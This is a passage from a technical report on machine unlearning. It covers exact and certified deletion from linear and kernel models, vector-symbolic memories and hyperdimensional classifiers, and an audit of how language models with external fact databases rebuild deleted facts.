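$$Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} \Theta & \xi \\ \xi^\top & \theta \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q'^{-1} = \Theta - \frac{\xi \xi^\top}{\theta}$$

Updating the inverse takes about $n^2$ operations. Each remaining coefficient changes by $-\xi_i \alpha_r / \theta$, where $\alpha_r$ is the deleted example's coefficient.

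With the similarity $k(x,x') = xx'$, the three-point case becomes a kernel model with coefficients $1/15$, $-13/15$ and $18/15$. After $(3,7)$ is deleted, the update changes the remaining two coefficients to $2/3$ and $1/3$. The slope of the fitted line is then $2/3 \times 1 + 1/3 \times 2 = 4/3$, which again matches retraining. Dropping the third term without updating the other coefficients would give a slope of $-5/3$. Deleting the stored example is not enough because the example also influenced every other coefficient, which does not happen in a nearest-neighbour classifier.

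A kernel model needs the training inputs $x_i$ to make predictions, so every copy of the model contains a copy of the data. To delete an example, the developer must erase its input, its label and its row and column of the table from every copy and backup. Storage also grows with the square of the number of examples. For a million examples, the inverse has $10^{12}$ entries and takes up about 8 terabytes at 8 bytes per entry.

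Chen and colleagues recommend the $n \times n$ form when there are more features than examples, as in one of their data sets, which has 800 examples with a million features each. When there are more examples than features, as in a set of 104,033 heartbeat recordings with 21 features each, they recommend a table whose size depends on the number of features.

Random features can keep the table small for curved fits too. They approximate the kernel with a fixed number of randomly chosen functions of the input, which turns the problem back into ridge regression. Polat and colleagues used 2,048 of them on 35,476 training crystals. The matrix $A$ then takes about 34 megabytes, compared with about 10 gigabytes for the full kernel table, and the model can predict without the training examples. The developer must choose the random functions without looking at the data. Aldaghri and colleagues warn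 that projections fitted to the data leak information about it, so the developer would have to update them after each deletion.

### An exact deletion can leave good predictions

Polat and colleagues call the retrained model's expected error on a deleted example the "deletion floor". It is easy to calculate for ridge regression with a fixed penalty, because the error after deletion is the original error divided by $1 - h$. In the three-point case, the error changes from $-1.2$ to $-1.2/0.4 = -3$, so the retrained model predicts 4 where the true answer is 7.

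A model's error on a deleted point is much lower when similar examples remain in the training data. In artificial data made of families of near-identical points, the typical squared error on a deleted point was 0.326 times the model's ordinary test error when no other member of its family remained. When one remained, it was 0.041 times, about an eighth as much.

In the crystal experiments, several approximate methods barely changed the model, and their error on the deleted records stayed close to that of exact retraining. The unedited model's error on those records was also close, at 93% of the retrained model's, so a model's error on a deleted record is weak evidence of whether the record was deleted. Another method deliberately raised the model's error on the deleted records to about three times the retrained model's, which also raised its error on ordinary test data by 8.3%.

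Certified removal even limits how large such failures can be. Suppose the retrained reference has an expected loss of 0.1 on a deleted example, on a scale from 0 to 1. Polat and colleagues prove that a method which raises the loss to 0.5 can satisfy certified removal with $\delta = 0$ only if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln 5$, about 1.6. If a retrained model could still answer a hazardous question, a model that meets a strong certificate must also be able to answer it.

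### Newton steps and an error budget

Logistic regression, the standard linear model for yes-or-no questions, has no fixed sums from which a deleted example's contribution can be subtracted. The curvature of its loss depends on the current weights, so deleting an example changes the weights and therefore how much every other example contributes to the curvature. Guo and colleagues delete examples from such models approximately and hide the remaining error with noise.

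At the trained weights $w^*$, the slopes of all the examples' losses and of the penalty cancel out. Removing an example upsets this balance by an amount $\Delta$, which is the slope of that example's loss plus its share of the penalty. A Newton step corrects for this:

$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1} \Delta$$

Here $H$ is the curvature of the remaining loss at $w^*$. The step treats that loss as a bowl with constant curvature and jumps to the bottom. For ridge regression the loss really is such a bowl, so the step lands exactly on the retrained weights, with $\varepsilon = 0$ and no noise. For logistic regression it lands slightly off, where the remaining loss still has a small slope $u$. If every feature list has length at most 1, Guo and colleagues' worst-case bound is

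$$\lVert u \rVert \le \frac{1}{\lambda^2 (n-1)}$$

To keep $u$ from revealing the deleted example, the developer draws a random vector $\beta$ before training and adds $\beta^\top w$ to the loss. After the Newton step, the weights are what exact retraining would have produced if the random vector had been $\beta - u$. If the noise is large compared with $u$, then $\beta$ and $\beta - u$ are almost equally likely draws, so an investigator who does not know $\beta$ can hardly distinguish the Newton step from exact retraining.

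With normally distributed noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the certificate holds while the total leftover slope is at most

$$\frac{\sigma \varepsilon}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{2 \ln(1.5/\delta)}$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-4}$, this budget is about $\sigma/4.4$. Each deletion uses some of it, so the developer keeps a running total of the bounds on the leftover slopes. When a deletion would push the total over the budget, the system retrains from scratch with a new random vector. More noise allows more deletions but makes the model less accurate.

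Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of ten kinds of scene. Accuracy fell from 88.6% for an ordinary model to 83.3% for one that allowed over 10,000 deletions before retraining. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for training. These figures rely on a bound computed from the actual data. In a test on handwritten digits, that bound was several orders of magnitude tighter than the worst-case bound, and removing oddly shaped digits used far more of the budget than removing typical ones.

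Ten thousand images are about 1% of that collection, so deleting a large domain could still exhaust the budget. In the worst case, the bound grows with $m^2$ when $m$ examples are deleted in one step, but only with $m$ when they are deleted one at a time. The proof also requires a convex loss, for which every local minimum is a global minimum. Deep networks do not meet this condition, so they need different certificates.

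### Certificates since 2025

The early proofs work best when examples greatly outnumber weights. In *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) found that when the two grow in proportion, one Newton step is not enough to keep the model accurate under a certificate with $\delta = 0$, even for a single deletion, but two steps are.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) concludes instead that one step is enough in the same setting. The results differ because this paper uses a different certificate, which requires that telling the unlearned model from a retrained one be at least as hard as telling apart two bell curves of width 1 whose centres are $\varepsilon$ apart. This condition suits normally distributed noise, whereas the older one forces the developer to add much more noise when the model has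 many weights.

The two values of $\varepsilon$ are therefore not interchangeable. Under the bell-curve certificate with $\varepsilon = 1$, an investigator who starts with even odds can be right at most 69% of the time, but the evidence can occasionally be much stronger than the older certificate would allow. In the older certificate's terms, the bell-curve certificate allows a $\delta$ of about 0.13 at $\varepsilon = 1$, compared with the 0.0001 that Guo and colleagues used.

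Both results cover only deletions that are small compared with the training set. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (Doikov and Koloskova, 2026) proves guarantees even when deletion moves the best weights a long way, as deleting a whole domain might. Its method repeats a modified Newton step until the weights are close to the retrained ones, then adds noise. The noise is smaller in directions that the retained data determine precisely and larger in the others. For logistic regression, a more precise result takes only a few more steps. The number of steps also depends on the share of data removed and on how well the original model predicted that data.

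Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, match the noise to the deleted example instead of assuming the worst case for every example. They bound how much the deleted example influenced the weights at each training step, then train for a few more steps on the retain set with just enough noise to hide that influence. In a test on estimating distances in photographs, with 38,400 training examples, the typical example needed about an eleventh of the noise level required when every example gets the same noise. The certificate covers a single deletion request, which may include several examples, but not a series of requests.

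They also show what happens when training stops early, even though the closed-form update and the Newton step both assume that it reaches the exact minimum. After 1,000 training steps, the Newton certificate had an $\varepsilon$ of about 4,000, which guarantees nothing. It became competitive only after about 5,000 steps.

Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Efficient machine unlearning with minimax optimality*, consider a developer who has the trained weights and the forget set but only a sample of the retained data. They estimate the curvature from the sample, though a developer who had stored $A$ and $b$ would not need this estimate. They prove that, for squared loss, no method can do substantially better with the same information. They aim to correct a model distorted by bad data and do not require the result to hide what the forget set contained.

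Lu, Sekhari and Sridharan (2025), in *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms*, change the standard of comparison. Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. Only these nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Deleting one can turn a previously irrelevant example into a support vector, so matching the retrained reference may require keeping all the data.

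Lu and colleagues instead compare the system with one trained only on the original support vectors, minus any deleted ones. Deleting an example that is not a support vector therefore requires no change to the model. This is not exact unlearning in this report's terms, because the reference system's training data leaves out much of the retain set. But their definition is stricter in that it applies to everything the system stores, including saved examples and statistics, whereas the usual definition covers only the model. A kernel model that updated its coefficients but kept the deleted example on disk would not meet their definition.

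### Exact deletion on frozen features

Linear models can do little with raw text or pixels. Developers therefore often put one on top of a feature extractor, a large pretrained network $\phi$ that turns each input into a list of useful numbers. They freeze the extractor and train only the linear part, called the head. A ridge head has the sums

$$A = \sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad b = \sum_i \phi(x_i)\, y_i$$

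Subtracting an example's terms gives exactly the head that retraining on the same features would produce. But if the extractor also learned from the forget set, retraining everything would produce a different extractor. This would change every term in both sums, including those of the retained examples, and subtracting terms cannot correct for that.

Guo and colleagues avoided the problem in their scene experiment by treating the extractor's training data, which included a billion Instagram images, as public and outside the guarantee. For private data, they proposed training the extractor with differential privacy and adding its $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ to those of the head. On photographs of house numbers, with a total $\varepsilon$ of about 0.1 and up to ten removals, this method reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

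Differential privacy is much less useful for deleting a domain, because its $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of records removed together. An extractor with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for one document has $\varepsilon = 50$ for 5,000 documents. The bound then allows the odds to shift by a factor of $e^{50}$, so it rules out almost nothing.

Hazardous knowledge is likely to be mostly in the extractor. Suppose a language model pretrained on biology papers supplies the features for a head that answers virology questions. Deleting every virology example from the head can be exact and take less than a second, but anyone with access to the features can train a new head, possibly with little data. Benarroch and colleagues trained their distance-judging head on patches from only 150 photographs, using features from DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large image collection. Deleting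 the head's data removes a hazardous capability only if the extractor had not already learned most of it.

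## Vector-symbolic memories

A ridge regression model computes its weights from sums over its training data. In a vector-symbolic memory, the sum itself is the memory, and deleting an item means subtracting it. Each item is a vector (a list of numbers) with random components, typically 1,000 to 10,000 of them. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) traces the approach to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when researchers wanted neural networks to represent symbols and the relations between them. The field is usually called "vector symbolic architectures" by researchers who work on symbols and "hyperdimensional computing" by those who build classifiers.

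### Binding, bundling and querying

A vector-symbolic memory spreads every item evenly over all the components of a vector, whereas ordinary computer memory puts each item at its own address. According to *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025), any subset of the components represents the same thing as the whole vector, only less precisely. Erasing part of the vector therefore can't delete an item.

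Items can share the same components because long random vectors are almost perpendicular. Cosine similarity, which measures this, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. For two random vectors with $D$ components, it is usually within about $1/\sqrt{D}$ of zero, or 0.01 when $D$ is 10,000.

Bundling adds vectors together, and the sum stays similar to each of them. Bundling alone does not record which items belong together. Kleyko and colleagues give the example of storing "a with b" and "b with c". The memory then contains a, b and c, but so would a memory that stored "a with c" and b by itself.

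Binding solves this by combining a key and a value into a new vector that resembles neither. The simplest version multiplies them component by component, written $\odot$. A memory of $n$ pairs is then

$$m = \sum_{i=1}^{n} k_i \odot v_i$$

If every component of a key is 1 or −1, multiplying by the key a second time undoes the binding. To look up key $k_j$, the system multiplies the memory by it:

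$$k_j \odot m = v_j + \sum_{i \ne j} k_j \odot k_i \odot v_i$$

The first term is the value being retrieved. *MIMONets* (2023) treats the other terms as noise, which matters less as the vectors get longer. The last step, called clean-up, compares the noisy result with a list of known values and picks the most similar one.

### Deletion as subtraction

Four dimensions are enough to show a deletion. Take these two pairs:

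$$k_1 = (1,1,-1,-1), \quad v_1 = (1,-1,1,-1)$$

$$k_2 = (1,-1,1,-1), \quad v_2 = (1,1,1,1)$$

Only four vectors can be mutually perpendicular in four dimensions, so the example uses one vector as both $v_1$ and $k_2$. Binding gives $k_1 \odot v_1 = (1,-1,-1,1)$ and $k_2 \odot v_2 = (1,-1,1,-1)$, and the memory is their sum:

$$m = (2,-2,0,0)$$

Querying $k_1$ returns $(2,-2,0,0)$, which has a similarity of 0.71 to $v_1$ and 0 to $v_2$, so clean-up picks $v_1$. To delete the first pair, the developer subtracts its bound vector:

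$$m' = (2,-2,0,0) - (1,-1,-1,1) = (1,-1,1,-1)$$

This is exactly $k_2 \odot v_2$, the memory of a system that never stored the first pair. Querying $k_2$ now returns $v_2$ without noise. Querying $k_1$ returns $(1,-1,-1,1)$, which has zero similarity to $v_1$.

The same argument works for any number of pairs and, as in ridge regression, for a large forget set, provided nobody used the deleted pairs to choose the other vectors.

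### Rounded totals and lost items

Many systems save space by storing only the sign of each component. If zeros stay zero, as in *Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026), the memory above becomes $(1,-1,0,0)$. Subtracting the first pair then gives $(0,0,1,-1)$ instead of $(1,-1,1,-1)$. A query with $k_1$ now returns a vector whose similarity to $v_1$ is −0.71. A memory that had never stored the pair would give 0, so the negative value shows that someone stored $v_1$ and later subtracted it.

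No formula can repair this in general, because a rounded 1 may stand for a total of 2 or 200. Keeping the full totals and rounding only a copy avoids the problem. For 1,000 stored items, each total fits in 10 bits, so a memory with 10,000 components takes 12.5 kilobytes, compared with 1.25 kilobytes at one bit per component.

The developer also needs to know exactly which vector to subtract. The system can recompute the bound vector if it still has a record of the original pair. If only the key is left, the system must first retrieve the value from the memory and clean it up. In the example, querying $k_1$ returns the noisy value $(2,-2,0,0)$. Binding this value to $k_1$ again without clean-up reproduces the whole memory, so subtracting the result would erase both pairs.

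Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products*, tested deletion from the key alone. Their system binds keys to values by circular convolution, which multiplies components across the two vectors and adds up the products in a fixed pattern. In each trial they overwrote 30 associations in sequence, retrieving each old value, subtracting it and adding a new one. If the retrieved value is wrong, the old association stays in memory and the system subtracts one that was never there. Recall stayed fairly stable when the system cleaned up retrieved values against a full list of values. It degraded quickly when the system only reduced each component of the retrieved value to its sign, and overwriting largely failed without clean-up.

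### Deleting examples from class prototypes

A hyperdimensional classifier keeps one vector per class, called a prototype. An encoder turns each input $x$ into a long vector $\phi(x)$, for instance by giving every feature its own random vector, multiplying that vector by the feature's value and adding up the results. In the simplest form of training, the prototype of class $c$ is the sum over that class's examples:

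$$P_c = \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \phi(x_i)$$

The classifier assigns a new input to the class whose prototype is most similar. Subtracting $\phi(x)$ from the prototype of its class deletes the training example $x$ and gives the same model as retraining on the retain set with the same encoder. *Classification using Hyperdimensional Computing* (Ge and Parhi, 2020) describes a system that recognises 21 European languages from their three-letter sequences with 96.7% accuracy. A developer could delete a document from such a system by recomputing the vectors for its sequences and subtracting them from the profile of its language, if the unrounded totals were still available.

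There seem to be few, if any, direct studies of unlearning in these classifiers. The closest is a study of privacy, *Prive-HD* (Khaleghi, Imani and Rosing, 2020), which points out that if two models differ by one training example, subtracting one from the other gives exactly that example's encoded vector. This supports deletion by subtraction, but it also exposes the deleted example to anyone who kept a copy of the old model, as with the sums in ridge regression. Multiplying an encoded vector by a feature's random vector and averaging over the components recovers the feature's approximate value. Khaleghi and colleagues used this method to reconstruct handwritten digits pixel by pixel.

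Exact subtraction removes an example without adding noise. Differential privacy instead hides the examples with noise, and it needs a lot because each example affects thousands of components. For inputs with 200 features and prototypes with 10,000 components, Khaleghi and colleagues calculate that the noise needed would destroy the model's accuracy, so they shorten and round the encoded vectors to reduce the amount required.

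### Retraining and learned encoders

Simple sums make mediocre classifiers, so developers usually correct them. If the model mistakes an example of class $i$ for class $j$, the usual rule adds a multiple of the example's vector to the right prototype and subtracts it from the wrong one:

$$P_i \leftarrow P_i + \alpha\,\phi(x), \qquad P_j \leftarrow P_j - \alpha\,\phi(x)$$

The final prototypes then depend on which examples the model misclassified during training, and a deleted example may have affected which ones those were. Suppose class A contains the encoded examples $(2,0)$ and $(2,-1)$ and class B contains $(3,4)$. The prototypes are $(4,-1)$ and $(3,4)$. If the model compares vectors by their dot product (the sum of the products of their components), it classifies all three examples correctly and makes no corrections.

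Deleting $(2,-1)$ by subtraction leaves prototypes of $(2,0)$ and $(3,4)$. But a model trained without that example would have mistaken $(2,0)$ for class B, since its dot products with the two prototypes are 4 and 6. With $\alpha = 1$, one correction gives $(4,0)$ and $(1,4)$, after which both examples are classified correctly. The deleted example never triggered a correction, so even a complete log of its corrections would not show what to undo. An exact deletion has to subtract the example from the original sums and repeat all the corrections on the retain set.

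In *Large-Margin Hyperdimensional Computing*, Zeulin, Galinina and colleagues (2026) explain that the corrections implicitly give each example a new weight. They also prove that a two-class hyperdimensional classifier is a special case of a linear support vector machine, which has a similar problem with deletion.

*What a Deletion Certificate Covers, and Where It Expires* (Ramesh, 2026) studies a memory that weights its stored values by fitting a support-vector boundary around their keys. Discarding a key with zero weight leaves the memory's current answers unchanged. However, in an example with three keys, a later addition gives the discarded key a non-zero weight when Ramesh refits the boundary to the full history. By contrast, the result of a plain sum doesn't depend on the order of additions and subtractions. Fitting also introduces numerical errors. Ramesh's first test completed only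 66 of 80 sequences of deletions and additions. With extra checks and recovery steps, all 5,120 operations succeeded, and the answers differed from those of a fresh fit by at most 0.53% of the range of the retained values.

Developers who want to delete by simple subtraction have to give up the accuracy that corrections bring. Poursiami, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *HDMark*, trained both kinds of classifier with the same encoder and 10,000 components:

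| Accuracy | Simple sums | 30 rounds of correction |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 82.7% | 95.0% |
| Images of clothing | 69.5% | 84.0% |
| Spoken letters | 88.5% | 93.4% |
| Motion-sensor readings | 84.5% | 93.1% |
| Average | 81.3% | 91.4% |

Testing a classifier's answers may not reveal whether its prototypes still contain an example. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) added 50 artificial inputs with arbitrary labels to the training data, repeating them until they made up 1% of it. Classifiers with corrections gave the assigned labels for an average of at least 47.7 of the 50 inputs. Classifiers made of simple sums did so for an average of only 3.0 to 7.7, close to chance, although the sums included every input.

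Someone who can read the prototypes may find much more than the predictions show. In *HDMark*, adding a hidden 64-bit code with 1% of each prototype's length left 99.9% of a digit classifier's predictions unchanged, but the owner of the secret key could recover 97.4% of the code's bits.

The encoder can also retain information about deleted examples, as preprocessing and feature extractors can in linear models. *Federated Hyperdimensional Computing* (Ergun, Chandrasekaran and Rosing, 2023) uses a trained image network as the first stage because hyperdimensional classifiers do poorly on complex photographs without one. If the developer has updated that network since adding an example, the recomputed vector will differ from the one in the prototype, so subtracting it will leave a residue.

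### How much one vector can hold

A bundle of $n$ unrelated items has a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each of them, while its similarity to a vector it does not contain is noise of about $1/\sqrt{D}$. The signal is therefore about $\sqrt{D/n}$ times the noise. With $D = 2{,}048$ components and $n = 5$ items, the similarity is 0.45 and the noise is 0.022, a ratio of about 20. With 500 items, the similarity falls to 0.045, only twice the noise. If clean-up compared the result with 1,000 wrong values, about 20 of them would be at least that similar by chance.

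In *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020) measured this limit by adding random vectors together. When they required the similarity to be at least twice the typical noise, vectors with 256, 512 and 1,024 components could hold about 50, 100 and 200 items. Requiring three times the noise halved these numbers. If the trend continues, vectors with 2,048 components can hold 200 to 400 items, depending on the threshold.

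Liu and colleagues set a stricter standard, counting a memory as within capacity only if it recalled every pair correctly in all 30 trials. Meeting this standard took on the order of 128 components per pair, so 2,048 components could hold about 16 pairs. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) puts the maximum at about half a bit of information per component, or about 128 bytes for 2,048 components.

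Subtraction remains exact in an overfull memory if the developer has the original item. A system that has to retrieve the item first will subtract the wrong one more often as the memory fills.

### Erasing a fact from a language model's memory

In *Kathleen Remembers*, Fountzoulas (2026) tested deletion by subtraction in a small language model that reads text one byte at a time. The main network keeps a fading summary of what it has read, which is too vague for exact recall. Fountzoulas added a "notebook", a vector-symbolic memory with 2,048 components that binds by circular convolution. The notebook pairs each byte, as the value, with a key derived from the seven bytes before it. The byte vectors are random and never change. A small trained write gate controls how strongly the notebook stores each pair.

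In the deletion experiment, the model read five facts placed among random filler words. Each fact was a six-byte key followed by a six-byte value, and the model then had to complete the value for a given key. To erase a fact, Fountzoulas recomputed the fact's bound vectors from the text and subtracted them from the notebook. The experiment used texts of 512 bytes, the longest in training, and texts four times as long.

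| Bytes recalled correctly | 512-byte text | 2,048-byte text |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 82.5% | 81.0% |
| Erased fact | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| The other four facts | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Erased fact, using the notebook alone | 3.5% | 2.6% |

Recall of the erased fact fell to chance, which is 3.8%. Recall of the other facts did not fall, and may have improved slightly because the notebook held less noise. The last row is a check that the fact was gone from the notebook and not just overridden by the main network.

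Temporary subtraction can also show which fact to delete. Fountzoulas removed each fact in turn and measured how much the score of the model's chosen byte dropped. For every correct byte of a value, the largest drop came from removing the fact that contained it.

Chance-level recall of an erased fact is weaker evidence of deletion than a match with a model that never read the fact. The main network's fading summary still includes the erased text. The notebook's keys also overlap, so the pairs stored just after a fact contain some of its bytes. Subtracting only the fact's own pairs leaves those bytes in place.

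A later version of the notebook adds another complication, because it fades its old contents slightly with every write. If $\beta_t$ is the strength of the write at position $t$ and $g$ is the fading rate, the weight left to subtract is

$$\beta_t \prod_{s>t} (1 - g\,\beta_s)$$

Subtracting the fact at the original strength $\beta_t$ would remove too much. Even with the right weight, the facts stored earlier would remain slightly weaker than if the model had never read the deleted fact.

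The models in these experiments had only 0.2 to 3.4 million parameters. A notebook added little when Fountzoulas attached it to a model that works with whole words. This was because the words before a repeated word usually differ from those before its first appearance, so the keys no longer match. Most large language models work with words or pieces of words, so they may benefit less from this kind of memory.

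The erased facts were also ones the model had just read in its context window, not knowledge acquired in pretraining, and the subtraction left the network's weights unchanged. To delete virology this way, a developer would have to store it in the memory and keep it out of the weights. Language models with external fact databases are also designed to separate knowledge in this way. The memory would need to be far larger too. At the five-fact experiment's ratio of components to facts, a million facts would require a vector of about 410 million components.

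## Language models that keep facts in an external database

An ordinary language model stores many facts in its weights, because every name and date in the training text counts towards the loss like any other word. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) introduces a Limited Memory Language Model (LMLM) that instead learns during pretraining to look facts up in a database. Its training leaves those facts out of the loss.

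### How pretraining keeps facts out of the weights

An LMLM's database stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769. Zhao and colleagues extracted these facts from about 3 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of Wikipedia text. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to mark the facts in a small sample and discarded the least reliable markings. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the remaining markings and ran it over the whole corpus, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.

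The marking inserts a lookup into the text before each fact. "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" becomes "Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769". The model trains on this text by predicting each next token, with the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $x_t$, given the tokens before it. The mask $m_t$ is 0 for the value inside the brackets and 1 for almost everything else. Training therefore penalises the model for failing to start a lookup or for writing the wrong query, but not for failing to predict the value that the lookup returns. Training also penalises errors in the second copy of the date, but the model can copy that from the brackets.

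When the trained model writes a query, the system compares the query's meaning with that of every database entry, using lists of numbers that a separate small network computes. It then inserts the value of the most similar entry into the text, or the word "unknown" if no entry reaches a similarity of 0.6.

Some information can still reach the weights. The mask covers only the facts that the annotating model found, so a date it missed still affects the weights. The queries also count towards the loss, so a model trained on medical records might learn to look up a certain person's cancer treatment. That query would reveal something even after the developer had deleted the answer. Deleting a document's facts from the database also does not exactly unlearn the document, because a model retrained without it would not have trained on its other words.

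Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the more common way to connect a model to outside text. The system finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt of an ordinary model. That model learned many facts in pretraining, so it can still use those facts after someone deletes the passages that contain them.

### Accuracy, cost and what the weights still contain

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 million to 382 million parameters, each in at most eight days of computing time on one H100 processor. Annotating the corpus takes additional work, and having the model write lookup queries slows both training and use.

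In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed a successor that reduces this overhead. The model writes a single marker, and the system uses the model's internal state at that point as the query. Facts can be any short piece of text, which let them go beyond Wikipedia and build a database of 2.2 billion entries. Each entry links to its source document, so a developer could delete everything from one source with a simple filter. Deleting one fact is harder, because the database has a separate entry for every place where that fact was annotated.

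Both groups compared their models with ordinary ones of the same size trained on the same text. They also switched off the lookups to measure how well the models performed using only their weights. In the table, T-REx tests whether a model can complete factual sentences, PopQA contains questions about less well-known subjects, and SimpleQA contains difficult questions with one clear answer. FactScore is the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports.

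| Test | Ordinary model | With database | Lookups off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, 382M: T-REx | 52.0% | 58.1% | 38.5% |
| LMLM, 382M: FactScore | 14.0% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: T-REx | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: PopQA | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: SimpleQA | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Co-LMLM, 360M: FactScore | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |

With its database, the 382M model scored close to Llama 2 7B, an ordinary model about 18 times larger, which got 60.5% on T-REx and 34.0% on FactScore. An ordinary 355M model with RAG scored higher than an LMLM of the same size on T-REx (75.8% against 58.7%) but lower on other tests, including PopQA (37.5% against 52.0%).

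The last column shows that the weights still hold some knowledge. Without its database, the LMLM completed 38.5% of the T-REx sentences. Some of these are easy to guess. For example, one describes a man as "an Indian" and leaves out his occupation, and "actor" is a reasonable guess. On SimpleQA, where guessing rarely works, the weights alone got almost nothing right. But even without lookups, Co-LMLM's biographies were more accurate than the ordinary model's, so the training had not kept all biographical knowledge out of the weights.

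### Testing deletion on invented authors

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters to look up the answers in a database, then deleted the entries for 5% of the questions. A statistical test found no detectable difference between the resulting model and one that had never trained on those questions (p = 0.31, with a threshold of 0.05). Deletion required no training and did not reduce the model's performance on other questions.

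A high p-value means that this test found no difference, which is weaker than proof that none exists. The authors were also invented, so the model could not have learned about them during its ordinary pretraining. Adding a database to an existing model in this way does not remove the facts already in its weights.

### An audit of 12,228 deletions

A model can answer correctly after a deletion because the fact is still in its weights or because the database still leads to the answer. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated these causes by testing the released 382M LMLM under three conditions:

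- **Database intact.** The fact is present and lookups work, which gives the model's normal accuracy.
- **Fact deleted, lookups on.** A correct answer may come from the weights or from another entry.
- **Fact deleted, lookups off.** A correct answer has to come from the weights, or from a guess.

The experiment used 100 facts from the released LMLM database and twelve small databases built for it about countries, politicians and sports. Each deletion removed the fact and every entry that stated it under another name. The experiment tested 2,038 deleted facts with six wordings each, such as a direct question or a sentence to complete, for a total of 12,228 tests.

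With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer in 14 tests (0.11%). Raeesi and Roed conclude that the weights contain almost none of the deleted facts, but their test was weak. The model received the word "unknown" in place of a database value, and because it was trained to copy whatever a lookup returned, this probably steered it away from answers it might otherwise have given. Feldman and colleagues prevented their model from starting a lookup at all, and it still completed a third of the T-REx sentences. The two studies used different models and facts, so their figures are not directly comparable, but 0.11% is best read as a minimum. A stricter test would fine-tune the model on some of the deleted facts and then ask about the others, as Deeb and Roger did with ordinary models.

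### How neighbouring entries rebuild a deleted fact

More answers returned through the database. Suppose a developer deletes (United States, capital) → Washington, D.C., along with versions such as (USA, capital city). The database still contains another entry:

(Government of United States, seat of government) → Washington, D.C.

After the entry for (United States, capital) is deleted, another entry with the value "Washington, D.C." can remain in the database. The search for other names does not catch it because its subject and relation are different. When someone asks for the capital, the model writes its usual query for (United States, capital), and the system returns the most similar entry left, which happens to be this one. The model then copies "Washington, D.C." into its answer, although its weights may not contain the fact and no copy of the deleted entry remains in the database.

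If the nearest remaining entry after a deletion is (United States, largest city) → New York City, the model answers "New York City". The deletion has worked, but the user gets a confident false answer when "unknown" would have been more honest.

Raeesi and Roed designed their databases to provoke such failures:

| Database | Contents | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, lookups on |
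|---|---|---|---|
| Released LMLM | Facts from Wikipedia | 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | Each fact once | 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Also similar entries with different answers | 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Also differently worded entries with the same answer | 33% | 13.6% |

Almost all the correct answers after deletion came from neighbouring entries. The averages understate the problem, because three of the twelve custom databases produced almost no correct answers even before deletion, which left almost nothing to recover. Excluding one of these, the noisy database about politicians, raises the average for the noisy databases from 13.6% to about 21%. In the noisy database about countries, between 23% and 46% of the deleted answers came back, depending on the wording.

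The audited system returned the nearest entry even when none reached the similarity threshold. If it returned "unknown" instead, it would probably rebuild fewer deleted facts, but it would also fail on more legitimate queries with unusual wording.

The low figure for the released database is encouraging but is based on only 100 facts. Raeesi and Roed leave testing on all 54.6 million entries to future work. A larger database has more entries that could stand in for a deleted one.

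They suggest storing alternative names as pointers to a single record, so that one deletion removes them all. They also suggest deleting every entry within a certain similarity of the target. This would probably delete the entry for the seat of government, but might also delete the one for the largest city. Losing neighbouring facts is a serious drawback when one person wants one fact removed, but it matters less for a hazardous subject, where the developer wants those facts gone too.

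Deletion must also reach copies outside the database. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems with long-term memory, warns that a deleted record can survive in material derived from it, such as a summary. Even after a complete deletion, a model may be able to infer the missing fact from the remaining data.

### Deleting keys and stored patterns in image models

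Two recent designs use external memories to delete training images or people from vision models. Both store each item separately, so removing one is simpler than subtracting it from a memory that adds many items together in the same vector.

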